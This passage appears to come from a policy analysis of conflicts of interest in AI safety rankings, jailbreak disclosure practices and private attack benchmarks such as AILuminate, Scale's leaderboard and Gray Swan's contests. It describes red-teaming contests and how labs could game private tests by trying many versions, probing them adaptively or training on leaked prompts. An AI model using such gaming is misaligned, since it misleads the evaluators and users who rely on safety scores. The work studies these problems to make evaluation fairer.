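How much the conflict policy adds depends on its terms. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, shows how specific those terms can be. Transluce discloses what share of its revenue comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 32% came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations, and nothing came from the companies themselves. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers, and it bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they or their spouse have a significant financial interest. It also promises to disclose which evaluations were paid,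 though it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026.

Employees of two labs supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue, and many of them probably own shares in those labs. Disclosing that figure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it lets readers decide how much it worries them. The matching figure for Gray Swan would be the share of its revenue that comes from developers on its tracker, with a separate figure for each large customer.

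The financial data company MSCI keeps its analysts out of fee negotiations under its *Independence and Avoidance of Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the share of revenue from each lab | Heavy dependence on one customer | Hopes of a future contract |
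| Removing staff with shares in a lab from work on its models | An analyst's personal financial interest | The company's interest in keeping a customer |
| Keeping analysts out of fee negotiations | Pressure on an analyst during a sale | Executives who oversee both sales and rankings |
| Cooling-off periods | A tester who goes straight to a job at a ranked lab | Friendships, and jobs that start later |
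| Publishing results in full | A summary that doesn't match the data | A test designed to suit a customer |

Gray Swan's launch announcement, carried by IT Business Net, names five models from Anthropic and OpenAI as having the lowest reward-hacking rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. But Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 8.0% on the tracker, which is lower than the highest of those five rates. The error is probably innocent, since Neon is the newest model on the tracker and the sentence may predate its result. Readers can spot the error because Gray Swan publishes the scores, but the attack items are private, so readers can't check in the same way whether it chose fair ones.

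### The case for letting vendors rank models

Gray Swan's defenders can reply that few others could do the work, because skilled attackers are scarce and finding attacks that work on the strongest models takes prizes and a large community. A university team with no ties to any lab might produce an unbiased ranking from weak attacks, but every leading model would then score near zero. A business choosing between those models might find a test with stronger attacks more useful, even if the company running it has a conflict of interest.

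This is a good argument for using vendors' attacks, but a weaker one for letting the same company choose the final test, score the models and publish the ranking. Gray Swan already gives the UK AI Security Institute all the data from its injection contest, so an outside body could in principle do the scoring. That body would still depend on the vendor for attacks, but the vendor would no longer control the whole process.

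Reputation also gives vendors a reason to be fair. If customers caught Gray Swan favouring a lab, its ranking would lose much of its value, and its private tests might too. Scale AI faced a similar loss of trust. Within days of the Meta deal, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. But labs could act without proof of misuse in that case, because they had reason to worry that a supplier part-owned by a rival would see their secrets. Bias in a leaderboard is harder to detect, and the labs it favours have no reason to complain.

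### Bond ratings when the borrower pays

Credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and a change in how one of them charged can help show whether payment affected ratings. Companies that issue bonds want high ratings because lenders then accept lower interest. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it also switched to issuers.

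*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the quality of borrowers could not explain a gap between their ratings. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

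The increase in S&P's ratings was concentrated where the conflict of interest was greatest, in bonds likely to bring in larger fees or with lower credit quality. The higher ratings could be a correction if S&P had been too strict before, but a general correction would not easily explain this pattern.

The comparison with AI rankings is imperfect. Issuers paid S&P for the rating itself, whereas Gray Swan says that no lab pays for its tracker. Investors can also eventually see which bonds default, while nobody keeps a complete count of successful attacks on AI models. The study's design would still work well for AI rankings. Researchers could compare a developer's scores on Gray Swan's tracker with its scores on an unconnected ranking, before and after it became a Gray Swan customer. If its Gray Swan scores improved more, either the purchased data was helping mainly on Gray Swan's tests or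 Gray Swan was going easier on its customer, but the comparison alone could not show which.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire private auditors each year to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid these auditors themselves. The team worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories and randomly picked about half of them for a new system.

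Under the new system, the regulator's partners assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, probably because they could no longer count on a false report.

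The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Paying auditors from a central pool might achieve much less if nobody checked their work.

AI safety rankings also lack some of the conditions that made the Gujarat system work. Technicians could measure the same chimney again, but two competent red teams may find different weaknesses in the same model, and both may be right. Factories passed or failed against a legal limit, so auditors had a clear reason to report numbers just below it. A safety ranking usually has no such limit, though competition for first place may have a similar effect. Assigning auditors by lottery also requires many qualified auditors with no ties to the companies they might audit, and they may be hard to find in AI security.

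### Antivirus tests

Antivirus testing is a closer parallel. Testers run security products against collections of malicious software, publish the results, and often sell private tests or other services to the products' makers. In 2008, testers and vendors founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which adopted a standard for public tests in 2018. Testers who follow the standard notify vendors, publish a test plan and give vendors a chance to comment.

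These rules can expose a test that treats one vendor differently from another, or one whose method changes after the results come in. They are less effective against a tester that is lenient with every paying vendor. Vendors also belong to AMTSO, which sets the rules. In 2018, the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, alleging that they had used the standard to shut out testers who didn't follow it. NSS Labs dropped the case before a court ruled on the allegation.

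An AI version would face the same question of who writes the rules and would have fewer attacks to work with. Criminals produce far more new malware than antivirus testers can use, so a tester can constantly replace its samples. Attacks that break the strongest AI models are rare, and Gray Swan may have to run a contest to get more. A tester that showed vendors its attacks in advance would also give them training data.

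### Changing who pays and who chooses

The easiest remedy is for ranking companies to disclose their customers. A company could mark each developer that had bought attacks, testing or defences from it in the past four years, and say which of these the developer bought. Readers could then see whether customers rank higher than other developers. Some labs would object, and confidentiality agreements may prevent this, but a company could make disclosure a condition of new contracts.

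Labs, insurers and large buyers of AI could go further by paying into a shared fund that pays testers a fixed fee whatever they find. The fund could assign testers to models at random and have a second tester repeat some of the work, as in Gujarat. But if the largest labs controlled the fund, the conflict of interest would move there.

The shortage of testers is a bigger obstacle. Suppose that five companies are good enough to test frontier models, and each sells to three of the five largest labs. On average, each lab would then have only two possible testers that don't sell to it. Picking one of them at random is better than letting the lab choose, but if either dropped out, only one would be left.

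Brundage and colleagues propose several of these changes for audits of AI companies. They call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Their audits would go much deeper than a ranking, with access to training processes, internal records and staff, but the same companies may end up producing both audits and rankings.

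### Why demand for outside auditors raises the stakes

Labs now need outside evaluators more than before. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

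Audits give ranking companies a new service to sell to the developers they rank. A well-known ranking is good advertising for an auditor, but ranking a developer harshly could lose the auditor a contract. Developers could also cite a good rank as evidence for an audit, so a small bias in a public ranking might carry over into documents that regulators rely on.

There is no agreed definition of an "independent" evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also rules out "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies for evaluators who work inside them. The chief executive of Artificial Analysis signed it in a personal capacity. The letter doesn't cover public rankings, but a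 company that sells attacks and red teaming to labs would struggle to meet the condition on commercial business if it wanted to be an embedded evaluator. That condition could also be awkward for Anthropic, because Accenture, which it has chosen as an evaluator, also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models.

So far, labs have had a large say in the terms on which they are assessed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors and includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had earlier published principles for its assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four assessors credible but says the arrangement falls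 short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

A lab that chooses its assessors, pays them and sets their terms has much the same power as the factories in Gujarat had. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would make it harder for a lab to let outsiders in only when it expected good results. But the assessors would still depend just as much on the lab's business.

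## When attacks are disclosed, and to whom first

OpenAI's principles for its outside assessors give the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. Software security has used this practice, called coordinated disclosure, for decades. A company that collects attacks on AI models must also decide whom to tell and when, and if it ranks those models too, its decision can change the rankings.

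### Coordinated disclosure in software

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes it. The company gets a limited time to write a fix and send it to users, and then the researcher publishes the details. The private period, or embargo, keeps the flaw from criminals while users are still unprotected. The deadline keeps the company from delaying a fix indefinitely.

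Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe embargoes of a few months, during which researchers could still warn other affected parties in private. Some flaws affect many companies at once. Since 1988 the coordination centre CERT/CC has taken in reports, arranged fixes across the affected companies and helped publish advisories afterwards. Both writers have a stake in the subject, since they look for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers including OpenAI.

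### Why AI models fit the pattern badly

Unlike many software bugs, a jailbreak can seldom be fixed completely. The developer can train the model against it or add a filter, which lowers the attack success rate (ASR), but usually not to zero. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, holds that developers can make jailbreaks rarer and less damaging but cannot completely prevent them. Google has given a similar reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

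The best rapid-response defence that Peng and colleagues tested stopped most unseen variants of known attacks, but not all of them. So an embargo that lasts "until the developer has fixed it" needs a measurable end point. It might end when reworded versions of the attack succeed less than 1% of the time, or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

Disclosure is also difficult because one jailbreak may work on models from several developers who share no code. When a flaw is in a software component that many products use, companies can look up who uses it. With a jailbreak, somebody has to try it on each model. Contracts can also restrict disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participants must sign nondisclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who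 reports a jailbreak to one of these programmes may warn a second developer whose model it also breaks.

An attack may also keep working after a developer patches it. OpenAI's "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks still had some success after several generations of training against them. Sometimes a developer doesn't seem to have patched at all. *Security Stress Test* (2026), published by FAR.AI, describes a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though its publication had given the developer all the information needed to fix it. With open-weight models, even a diligent developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

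A developer that runs a closed AI model on its own servers can protect every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update.

### What a collector can do with its attacks

The owner of an attack collection could publish everything immediately. This would be fair to developers, who would all get the attacks on the same day, but anyone who wanted to misuse a model would get them then too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers choose to publish on X because the alternative is an agreement that silences them indefinitely. They also warn that dissatisfied researchers may publish for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix.

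An embargo is the compromise. The rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, required participants to keep all submissions private until 30 days after the event ended. An attack submitted on the first day therefore had to stay private for 59 days, and one submitted on the last day for 30. The embargo's end date did not depend on whether anybody had fixed anything, and 30 days is short by software standards.

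Participants had to keep quiet about their attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the $171,800 in prizes, and Gray Swan told participants that they were "directly helping the labs secure their models". It also said that it did not train its own defences on their attacks. The rules give no date for sending the attacks to the labs, so readers of a later ranking cannot tell how much of a head start the sponsors had.

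Attacks are still useful after an embargo ends. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI, adds "n-day" attacks from its programme, meaning ones that are no longer new, to open testing tools. Developers can rerun them to check that an old hole has not reopened. Such a test would have caught the DeepSeek jailbreak. But once the attacks are in a free tool, any lab can train on them.

#### Telling only the labs

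Gray Swan's March 2026 paper followed this course for most of its data, with each partner lab receiving the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. But labs may also learn about attacks on rival models from each other. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other serious flaws, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which all six belong.

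The agreement limits how members may use the information, but the permitted uses are broad enough to affect rankings. Members may use it to generate synthetic data for fine-tuning models with known safety gaps, to strengthen defences against known attacks, and to build automated benchmarks. The same jailbreak could therefore end up in one member's training data and another member's safety test. An attack that Gray Swan gives to one member could in principle reach the other five, unless a contract forbids it.

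The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete security improvements at member firms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much members use the channel, which would help outsiders judge how widely one lab's attacks are shared. Developers outside the Forum don't receive what members share, although the Forum is working to bring in more companies.

#### Telling only governments, or nobody

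If a government agency held attacks that no lab had seen, it could use them to test models that had not been trained on them. But it could not fix the models itself, so users would stay exposed until the labs learned of the attacks. Governments also do not always learn about attacks that labs know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the usual bounty agreements stop researchers from telling governments what they found, and they want an exception for this. The Forum is still exploring how its members might share information with governments, and it warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to compulsory reporting.

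The last option is to release nothing, as Gray Swan does with the items in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The bounty programmes come close to this for the public. Anthropic's programme bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent. The lab knows about the flaw and can fix it, but customers may never learn that it existed or how long the repair took.

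Keeping attacks secret protects less than it seems to when the techniques behind them are already public. In research by one of the two writers, combining simple, publicly available techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request) in two of four frontier models. A collector that withheld those combinations would only have delayed an attacker willing to experiment.

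### A ranking in week 12

In a hypothetical case, a company collects several hundred attacks in week 0. It develops them on models outside its ranking so that no ranked model starts at a disadvantage. In week 2, it gives the attacks to the labs in its programme. In week 12, it tests the current models with the same attacks and publishes a ranking.

Alder and Birch take part, but Cedar does not. The table gives each lab's ASR on the collection in weeks 0 and 12, and on new attacks that no lab had seen by week 12.

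| Lab | Collection, week 0 | Collection, week 12 | New attacks, week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (took part) | 12% | 4% | 10% |
| Birch (took part) | 15% | 5% | 14% |
| Cedar (did not) | 8% | 7% | 7% |

The published ranking puts Alder first, Birch second and Cedar last. If the company had frozen the models in week 0, before anyone saw the attacks, Cedar would have come first. It also does best on the new attacks. A customer who relied on the week-12 ranking would therefore avoid Cedar, even though it is the most resistant to new attacks.

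The ranking therefore partly measures who took part. If Cedar had also received the attacks and cut its rate by two-thirds, as the other two did, it would have scored under 3% and come first again.

A ranking with a fixed test date also favours labs that happen to release a model between the handover and the test. Suppose Birch had trained a better model but planned to launch it in week 14. The company would have tested the old one, at 15%, and Birch would have come last even though it had the attacks for ten weeks.

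Alder's rate on the collection fell by 8 points and Cedar's by 1, a difference of 7 points. Between real labs, such a difference would not reliably measure the value of access, because labs differ in many other ways. For example, a lab that pays for attacks may also spend more on safety generally.

### Scoring before sharing

The simplest remedy is to score every model before its developer receives the attacks. In the example, the company would run its test between week 0 and week 2. Once it had tested the models, it could give the labs the attacks the same day. For models that already exist, a fair ranking would therefore mostly not conflict with quick repairs.

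The problem returns with the next generation of models. A model that Alder launches in week 20 can't have a first-contact score on this collection, because Alder will have had the attacks for 18 weeks. A strict rule would leave the model out of the ranking or require new attacks. Scale AI has a first-contact rule for its rankings, though any such rule needs a steady supply of fresh tests. Testing also causes a smaller leak, because testers usually send attacks to a closed model through its developer's servers, and the developer may be able to find them in its logs. "First contact" therefore means the first test run, since the developer may have seen the attacks by the time of a second run a month later.

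Publishing scores from both before and after the handover would give customers more information than a single score. A customer could see from Alder's 12% and 4% that its model started out weaker than Cedar's and that the lab fixed most of the known holes within ten weeks. Speed of repair is worth knowing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a public record of how long each model's developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. The second test should include some reworded attacks.

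A ranking company could also print an access date beside each model, the day its developer first received attacks from the same source. Alder's entry would read "week 2" and Cedar's "none". This would take almost no work, but a lab may have received attacks and never trained on them, or got them from another member of the Forum without the ranking company's knowledge. One date would not mean much for a lab with a running subscription, so the company would do better to state what share of the test's attack classes the lab had received before the model's release.

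### The case for telling labs first

Users benefit if the labs learn of the attacks early. Suppose outsiders find some of the same attacks independently and try them on Alder's model 1,000 times a week. They succeed 120 times a week at the 12% rate before Alder's repair, and 40 times at the 4% rate after it. Holding back the repair for ten weeks to keep it from distorting the ranking would therefore allow 800 extra successes. No ranking could justify that if the attacks were for getting help with a biological weapon.

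Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram already trains its members to jailbreak models. A public warning about an attack before a fix exists could help such people use the attack to collect dangerous information.

This argument holds only if the lab acts on the report. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A lab may have a legal reason to ignore such reports, since a record that it knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. When a lab does nothing, telling it privately protects nobody, which strengthens the case for a firm deadline.

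Anthropic lets anyone report jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from its Fable 5 model, without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

### The case for equal access

If an attack also works on Cedar's model, Cedar's users are as exposed as Alder's, and they had no say in whether Cedar joined the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Every lab would then also get access on the same date, so a later ranking would no longer depend on which labs were in the programme, though it would still depend on how heavily each lab trained on the attacks it received.

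Collectors have some good reasons not to share attacks with every developer. Labs that sponsor contests fund the prizes that attract attackers, and they may pay less if rivals get the same attacks free. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Some developers also have weak security or no record of fixing the flaws people report to them.

A sensible middle course is to give labs equal notice of dangerous attacks that work on several models, and to disclose the rest on ordinary commercial terms. An attack that makes a shopping agent recommend the wrong product, for example, is not urgent. To separate the two groups, people have to agree on which jailbreaks are severe.

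### Grading how severe a jailbreak is

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scheme that grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens the scheme to CVSS, the scoring system software companies use to rate security flaws.

A draft that Anthropic released some months earlier, for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, connects severity directly to disclosure. It came after the US government had shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak, and one of its aims was to let companies and governments discuss such cases in the same terms. A jailbreak gets points on four scales:

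- **capability gain**, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **breadth**, or how many different attack tasks it works on
- **ease of weaponization**, or how little work it takes to turn the technique into a real attack
- **discoverability**, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain automatically gets level 0.

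On the discoverability scale, a public technique gets the highest score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Posting a jailbreak online can therefore raise its severity even though neither the jailbreak nor the model has changed. The same would happen if an embargo ended or a private collection leaked. A jailbreak's grade can also fall over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, when nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

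Graders may also raise the level when a jailbreak exploits something basic in the model that will take a long time to patch. A fixed 30-day embargo works worst in these cases, because the attack would become public while the model was still vulnerable. To avoid this, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that once a fix is in place or a set period has passed, researchers could describe their work in general terms. They would withhold the full prompts and harmful replies, so the public would learn that the flaw existed but not how to exploit it.

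The Forum's members are developers, and developers look better if outsiders' jailbreaks are graded as minor. At present, labs themselves mostly grade the reports they receive, often by rules they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a standard that no single vendor controls and a right of appeal to an independent expert.

### A central place to report flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) had already made a broader proposal, covering all kinds of flaws in general-purpose AI systems. It called for standard flaw reports with agreed rules of conduct for researchers, developer-run disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it might affect. The shared infrastructure is the most relevant to rankings, because it would replace private arrangements between a collector and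 its customers.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if labs choose to engage with it. MLCommons plans a fuller framework for coordinated disclosure in the next version of its jailbreak benchmark, along with public leaderboards that name the systems tested. If MLCommons records when each developer was told about an attack, it could print that date next to the score.

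## Held-out and private attack sets

A ranking company can also try to keep its test attacks from every developer. It can withhold part of a collection, called a held-out set, and release or sell the rest, or it can use a private set, whose items it never publishes.

Keeping attacks secret stops a model from learning their exact text but, as the two-lab example showed, does less to prevent training on similar attacks. How much secrecy helps also depends on who can still see the attacks, and four private tests have rules on access that differ a good deal.

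### AILuminate

AILuminate, MLCommons' safety test for chatbots, covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to defamation. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice set and a hidden official one. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four versions of the test.

| Version | Prompts | Judge | Publishable result? |
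|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, open | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, public | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private judge | No |
| Official | 12,000, hidden | MLCommons' private judge | Yes |

MLCommons expects developers to tune their models with the practice prompts. The official test measures whether the improvement extends to prompts the developer hasn't seen. Both sets came from the same pool, which should make them about equally hard. For the same reason, the official results are weak evidence of how a model handles attacks unlike those in the practice set.

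MLCommons describes the demo prompts, which anyone can download, as a random sample of the official test. If that is true, a tenth of the hidden prompts are public. More likely, the description is imprecise and the demo prompts come from the practice set.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) also keeps its judge secret, because a developer that knew which models the judge combines could install them as a filter and get a perfect score from a system that was not perfectly safe. But the online practice test uses the same judge, so a developer can still learn a good deal about how it marks replies.

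Developers also may not study the hazard categories and tune a system to refuse those topics. The system they advertise must have the same weights, instructions and safety filters as the one MLCommons tested. Breaking these rules, even by accident, can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons checks compliance partly by technical means and partly by asking developers for periodic declarations, so some of the protection depends on developers' honesty.

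Even with secret prompts, AILuminate is a static test of single prompts. In a pilot study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised its prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automated improvement. Ghosh and colleagues accept that an expert attacker who adapted to a particular model would do much better than their prompts.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which MLCommons published in October 2026, Maple, Yucel and colleagues tested how much jailbreaks weaken a model's safety. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

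MLCommons builds its attack prompts from requests in AILuminate's public practice set. It keeps secret the list of jailbreaks it used, the finished prompts and the code that produces them. All the jailbreaks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a lab can train on the public versions without seeing MLCommons' prompts.

The benchmark excludes any model that testers used to make or tune the attacks, since those attacks would be unusually effective against it. However, it mistakenly included a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B that had helped generate the prompts for one attack. The team noticed only after running the tests. They kept the model in the results, warned that it might look worse than it should, and calculated that removing the attack would not change its grade. For the next version, the team will check candidate models against a record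 of every model used to make attacks.

The exclusion applies to individual models but not to related ones. The team also tuned attacks on Google's Gemma 2 9B and on DeepSeek-R1, then ranked two newer Gemma models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Models from the same developer often share weaknesses, so this could have put the newer ones at a disadvantage, but there is little sign that it did. Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked than when not attacked.

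### Scale AI's adversarial ranking

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranked models on 1,000 private prompts by counting the replies that could do serious harm. Ten full-time red teamers wrote the prompts, and they wrote 91.5% of the prompts without any particular model in mind. A colleague who had not written any of the prompts or seen any of the replies chose which prompts to keep.

Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) sets out which models may appear on the leaderboards. By default, a model is eligible only the first time its developer has any model tested on those prompts. If Scale tests one of a lab's models in May, a model the lab releases in September is ineligible, because the lab may have found the prompts in its records of the May test. Scale can make an exception for a major launch if it thinks the risk is low, in which case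 it shows the model in grey with a warning.

Such a strict rule uses up test sets quickly. Scale planned to refresh its rankings several times a year, but it marked this one as deprecated in January 2025.

The results also show that chance can affect a ranking even when the attacks are kept secret. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 8 serious violations, give or take 8, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo came sixth with 20, give or take 11. Their ranges overlap, so the order of the top six could be due to chance. Only the last two, Mistral Large with 37 and GPT-4o with 67, clearly did worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

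### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark

The attacks in the ART benchmark come from a contest that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, and about 62,000 succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge, then took up to five for each combination of model and harmful behaviour, which gave them 4,700 attacks covering 44 behaviours.

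When the organisers ran the attacks on 19 models, a single try produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 tries, most models showed nearly all of them. The organisers planned a private leaderboard, updated with attacks from later contests, so that labs could not train on the test.

Gray Swan (2025) announced in its summary of the contest that the co-sponsoring labs "get the full attack dataset" to build their own tests. The 4,700 attacks are a selection from that dataset, so the original test was hidden from the public and from labs that hadn't sponsored the contest, but not from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Gray Swan shared less after its later prompt injection contest.

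### Prompts that pass through the developer's servers

Even a private set can leak when testers send it to a closed model through the developer's servers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with a school exam, where pupils see the questions once and forget most of them. A developer can keep an exact copy of every prompt it receives.

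A lab could unintentionally train on test attacks that appear in its records. Its safety team searches those records for jailbreak attempts. If the team uses the suspicious prompts it collects to improve a filter, the test attacks may end up in the training data alongside other users' attacks, without anyone at the lab knowing where they came from.

Scale's first-time rule doesn't prevent this, but it limits the damage. MLCommons avoided the problem in its jailbreak benchmark by testing only open-weight models, which it could run through an independent hosting company. That protects the prompts well, but it leaves out the closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that many readers want to compare. MLCommons plans to add closed models in later versions, and will then face the same problem as Scale.

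A ranking company could also ask each lab to promise that it won't store the prompts. AILuminate, by Ghosh and colleagues, lists checking this with the lab's engineers as a possible safeguard. An outsider would find it hard to verify such a promise.

### Test attacks and training data from the same source

Scale's private test items, like Gray Swan's, may resemble the data it supplies to labs. Truong and colleagues see a risk that the tasks in customers' training data and those in Scale's tests may share patterns that give customers an advantage. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) also discusses Scale as an example of a private evaluator.

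Scale also gave developers its measurements of how well each attack tactic worked on each model. It did not publish them because it decided that doing so would help attackers. Sharing them with developers was a reasonable way to help protect users, but a developer that knows which tactics beat its model can train against those tactics without having any prompts from the test.

MLCommons deals with this problem by contract. It owns the AILuminate prompts, and the suppliers may not license them to anyone else. Such a contract is easier for a nonprofit that buys prompts than for a company whose business is selling attacks. The contract also can't stop a supplier's staff from reusing their ideas in prompts for another customer.

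### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A lab can improve its score on a private test without seeing any of the attacks by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best result.

Suppose the test has 1,000 attacks and a model's true ASR is 5%. The measured rate will differ from 5% by chance, and the typical size of that difference, the standard error, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

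Suppose the lab tests 20 versions that are equally good and whose chance errors are independent. The lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard errors below the true value, or 1.3 points here. The lab would publish a rate of about 3.7% for a model whose true rate is 5%.

| Equally good versions tested | Average ASR of the best one | How much better it looks than it is |
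|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 3.9% | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7% | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 3.3% | 1.7 points |

Most of the benefit comes from testing the first few versions. In practice, the benefit would usually be smaller than the table shows, because versions of the same model tend to fail on many of the same attacks. If the correlation between their errors were 0.75, the benefit from testing 20 versions would fall by half, to about 0.65 points.

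Even a small benefit can matter near the top of a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fifth in Scale's ranking with 16 violations. If Anthropic had been able to test 20 equally good versions with independent errors, the best result would have been about 9 violations, enough for second place. Scale's first-time rule largely prevents this.

A company can remove the error by choosing the winning version on one set of attacks and scoring it on another, because that version's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. Using four times as many attacks would only halve the error.

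### Learning from each score

Repeated testing is more harmful when the lab uses each score to decide what to try next. Suppose a lab's model scores 5.0% on the 1,000 attacks. The lab then adds a filter that blocks role-play, and the score falls to 3.2%. If the model gives the same replies each time, the lab knows that about 18 of the 50 attacks that worked used role-play. It can repeat this with other techniques until it knows roughly what the hidden set contains, and then build filters to match.

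If a lab fixes all its versions before the first test, the largest chance error grows roughly as √(log *k* ÷ *n*), where *k* is the number of versions and *n* the number of test items. A lab that started with 20 versions would need 160,000 to double the error. If each version instead depends on earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as √(*k* ÷ *n*), and 80 versions would be enough to double it.

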